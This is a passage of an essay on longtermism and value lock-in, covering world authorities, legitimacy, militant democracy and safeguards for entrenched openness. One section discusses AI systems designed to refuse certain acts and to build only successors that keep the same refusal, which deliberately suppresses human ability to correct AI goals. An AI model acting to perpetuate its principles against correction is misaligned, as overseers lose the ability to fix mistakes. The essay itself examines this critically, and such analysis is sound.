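All these plans need an enforcer, which Hanson thinks is the most dangerous part. A body that can stop any country from dominating the others must be stronger than each of them. If it must also hold back irreversible change, it has to watch and overrule people everywhere. Whoever took control of it could impose one set of values on the world. Hanson concludes that central powers able to promote a long reflection could cause the lock-in that MacAskill wants to prevent, and he complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

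Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some country locks in its values, and that a world authority would reduce this to 5 per cent. If there is also a 25 per cent chance that someone captures the authority and uses it to lock in their own values, the total risk rises to about 29 per cent. The authority would reduce the total risk only if the chance of capture were below about 16 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but defenders of such an authority have to argue that it would be hard to capture as well as useful.

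Ord shares some of Hanson's fear. He warns that a world run from a single point of control could bring global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values, and he guesses that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would be safer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a limit of roughly this kind. Its inspectors have no army and no say over members' other affairs, yet they have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. But United Nations investigators found that the Syrian government used sarin in 2017, four years after joining the convention. Keeping an international body too weak to dominate the world may also leave it unable to stop a determined government.

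MacAskill's example of an age when ideas were still fluid is the Hundred Schools of Thought in China, when Confucians and many others competed for influence. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, observes that the same era is known as the Warring States period, and that no empire existed to impose one doctrine. He does not recommend war, and he thinks diversity can have other sources, such as an advanced division of labour, but he advises anyone who fears rigidity to look for institutions that prevent empire. He also notes that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting lock-in came from conquest, which is a reason to distrust anyone who sets out to fix the world's values, whatever the motive.

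### Legislating without consent

Schliesser also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity, although neither the living nor the unborn have authorised them to. MacAskill is a leading defender of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Schliesser grants that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. A book forces nobody to do anything, so the objection matters most once somebody starts to enforce its ideas. At the one-month convention, for example, the country with the best AI would issue the invitations, and the delegates would decide for billions of people who had not chosen them for that purpose.

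Schliesser also distinguishes preserving many values from tolerating people who don't want to explore other values. He takes up the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's claim that people's basic interest is in not being forced into ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own. A rule that respected this interest would leave closed-minded communities alone and might require only that members be free to leave. The drawback is that some children would grow up hearing only their parents' views.

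*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) describes three common accounts of what gives a state the right to rule. One requires the consent of the governed, another a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and the third a fair democratic procedure. Most voters do not support longtermist policies, so such policies may fail all three tests. Future people also cannot consent to these policies or vote on them. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that this does not matter, because present governments do not rule over future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. His argument does not cover a rule that later people could not repeal, so permanent rules need a justification that ordinary laws do not.

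Some longtermists would answer that the stakes are high enough to outweigh concerns about legitimacy. Trillions of lives may depend on present choices, and most people accept that governments may take unusual measures in a war or a natural disaster. But anyone who sincerely believes that his values will save the future can use this argument, including someone who wants to lock those values in. Barrett and Schmidt warn that a government in a perpetual state of emergency should especially alarm longtermists, because it could abuse its powers and become permanent.

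Barrett and Schmidt think longtermists have reason to defend freedom and democracy even if only consequences matter. Free societies are less likely to lock in particular values and may find it easier to correct moral mistakes. They cite one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, which found that democracies do considerably better. This correlation may partly reflect wealth, since rich countries tend to be both democratic and able to plan ahead, but it still counts against the idea that people must suspend democracy to protect the future. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt accepts some limits on present freedom to protect future freedom, such as limits that slow climate change, but expects the two to conflict less often than one might fear.

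### Principles that machines could not drop

AI might let people entrench a principle without relying on a world government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states. Rivals who feared this might attack first. One option is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make the feared act difficult or impossible, for instance by having American AI systems refuse to take part. For this refusal to last, each system would help build its successor only if the successor kept the same guarantee.

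Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could build this reliably, and they see two dangers if someone did. Many researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals in order to correct serious mistakes, and this chain of refusals would deliberately suppress that ability. The same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Constitutions can entrench bad principles too, as Kentucky's did in 1850, but officials have to carry them out, and some may refuse. A chain of machines that accepted only successors like themselves would remove that protection. If good people tried to perfect the technique first because others will invent it anyway, they would start the kind of race MacAskill hoped to prevent.

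Permanence may be unnecessary here, however. Patell and Guest note that rivals might need reassurance only until they caught up or the strategic situation changed in some other way. They also discuss a milder measure: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how American AI systems should behave, and using institutional procedures to make the passage hard to remove. This would reassure rivals much less, because people often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to rule out. But people could still remove the principle if it proved mistaken.

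### Democracies that defend themselves

Some constitutions already protect democracy against voters who would abolish it. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar in exile, called for a "militant democracy" that would act against its enemies before they won power. Germany's Basic Law has an eternity clause that protects its basic principles from amendment, and it lets the Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order. The Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. The judges found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but saw no concrete signs that it could succeed.

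Algeria shows how such protection can go wrong. In December 1991 an Islamist party won the first round of the country's first multi-party parliamentary election. The army cancelled the second round in January, and its defenders said it was saving democracy from people who would have ended it. More than 100,000 people died in the civil war that followed, and the parliament Algerians had been electing never sat. Hanson's objection applies here on a smaller scale, because a force strong enough to protect democracy from the voters can also end it.

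The German arrangement is safer partly because of conditions outside the text. A German who rejects the Basic Law can move to another country, and foreign governments and courts can criticise the judges. The judges serve limited terms, and their successors may read the clauses differently. Article 146 also lets the people replace the whole document. A worldwide rule would leave nowhere to move to, and if AI systems enforced it, there might be no successors who read it differently. Germany's experience therefore supports entrenching openness in one country among many much more strongly than it supports entrenching it permanently everywhere.

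### What defenders could offer

Defenders of entrenched openness could make it easier to accept by limiting what it forbids. The rule might forbid only acts by which one group ends everyone else's ability to decide, such as conquest, the violent suppression of dissent, or handing enforcement to machines that nobody can switch off. It would leave out population limits, the settlement of space and what communities teach their own members. Few ways of life depend on conquering others, so this rule would restrict later people much less than the full list of MacAskill's suggestions.

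A society could also divide the power to enforce openness. If four independent bodies must all agree before anyone uses force, and each has a 25 per cent chance of capture, the chance that all four are captured is about 0.4 per cent. But a single captured body could block action against a real conqueror, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 68 per cent. Requiring only three of the four to agree would cut the risk of blocking to about 26 per cent but raise the risk that captured bodies could use force to about 5 per cent. Real bodies are also never fully independent, since one ideology or AI supplier could influence them all.

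The rule would need an expiry date or a compulsory review. An aggressor could simply wait out a fixed expiry date, so a review that leaves the rule in force until people agree on a replacement is safer. The interval between reviews should also stay the same, because lengthening it takes a decision away from people who are still children.

Finally, later generations need a workable way to end a rule they reject. For example, a rule might end if majorities voted against it twice, twenty years apart. A frightened majority could not abolish free debate in a single year, but a lasting change of mind would prevail, and the youngest voters in the second ballot would have been born after the first. If a majority voted to end free debate in 2150, its opponents would have until 2170 to answer it or prepare to leave. If the majority won again, its grandchildren might grow up unable to argue for a return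 to free debate. Defenders of permanent openness must either accept that risk or explain why people in 2170 should obey a rule that majorities have rejected twice.
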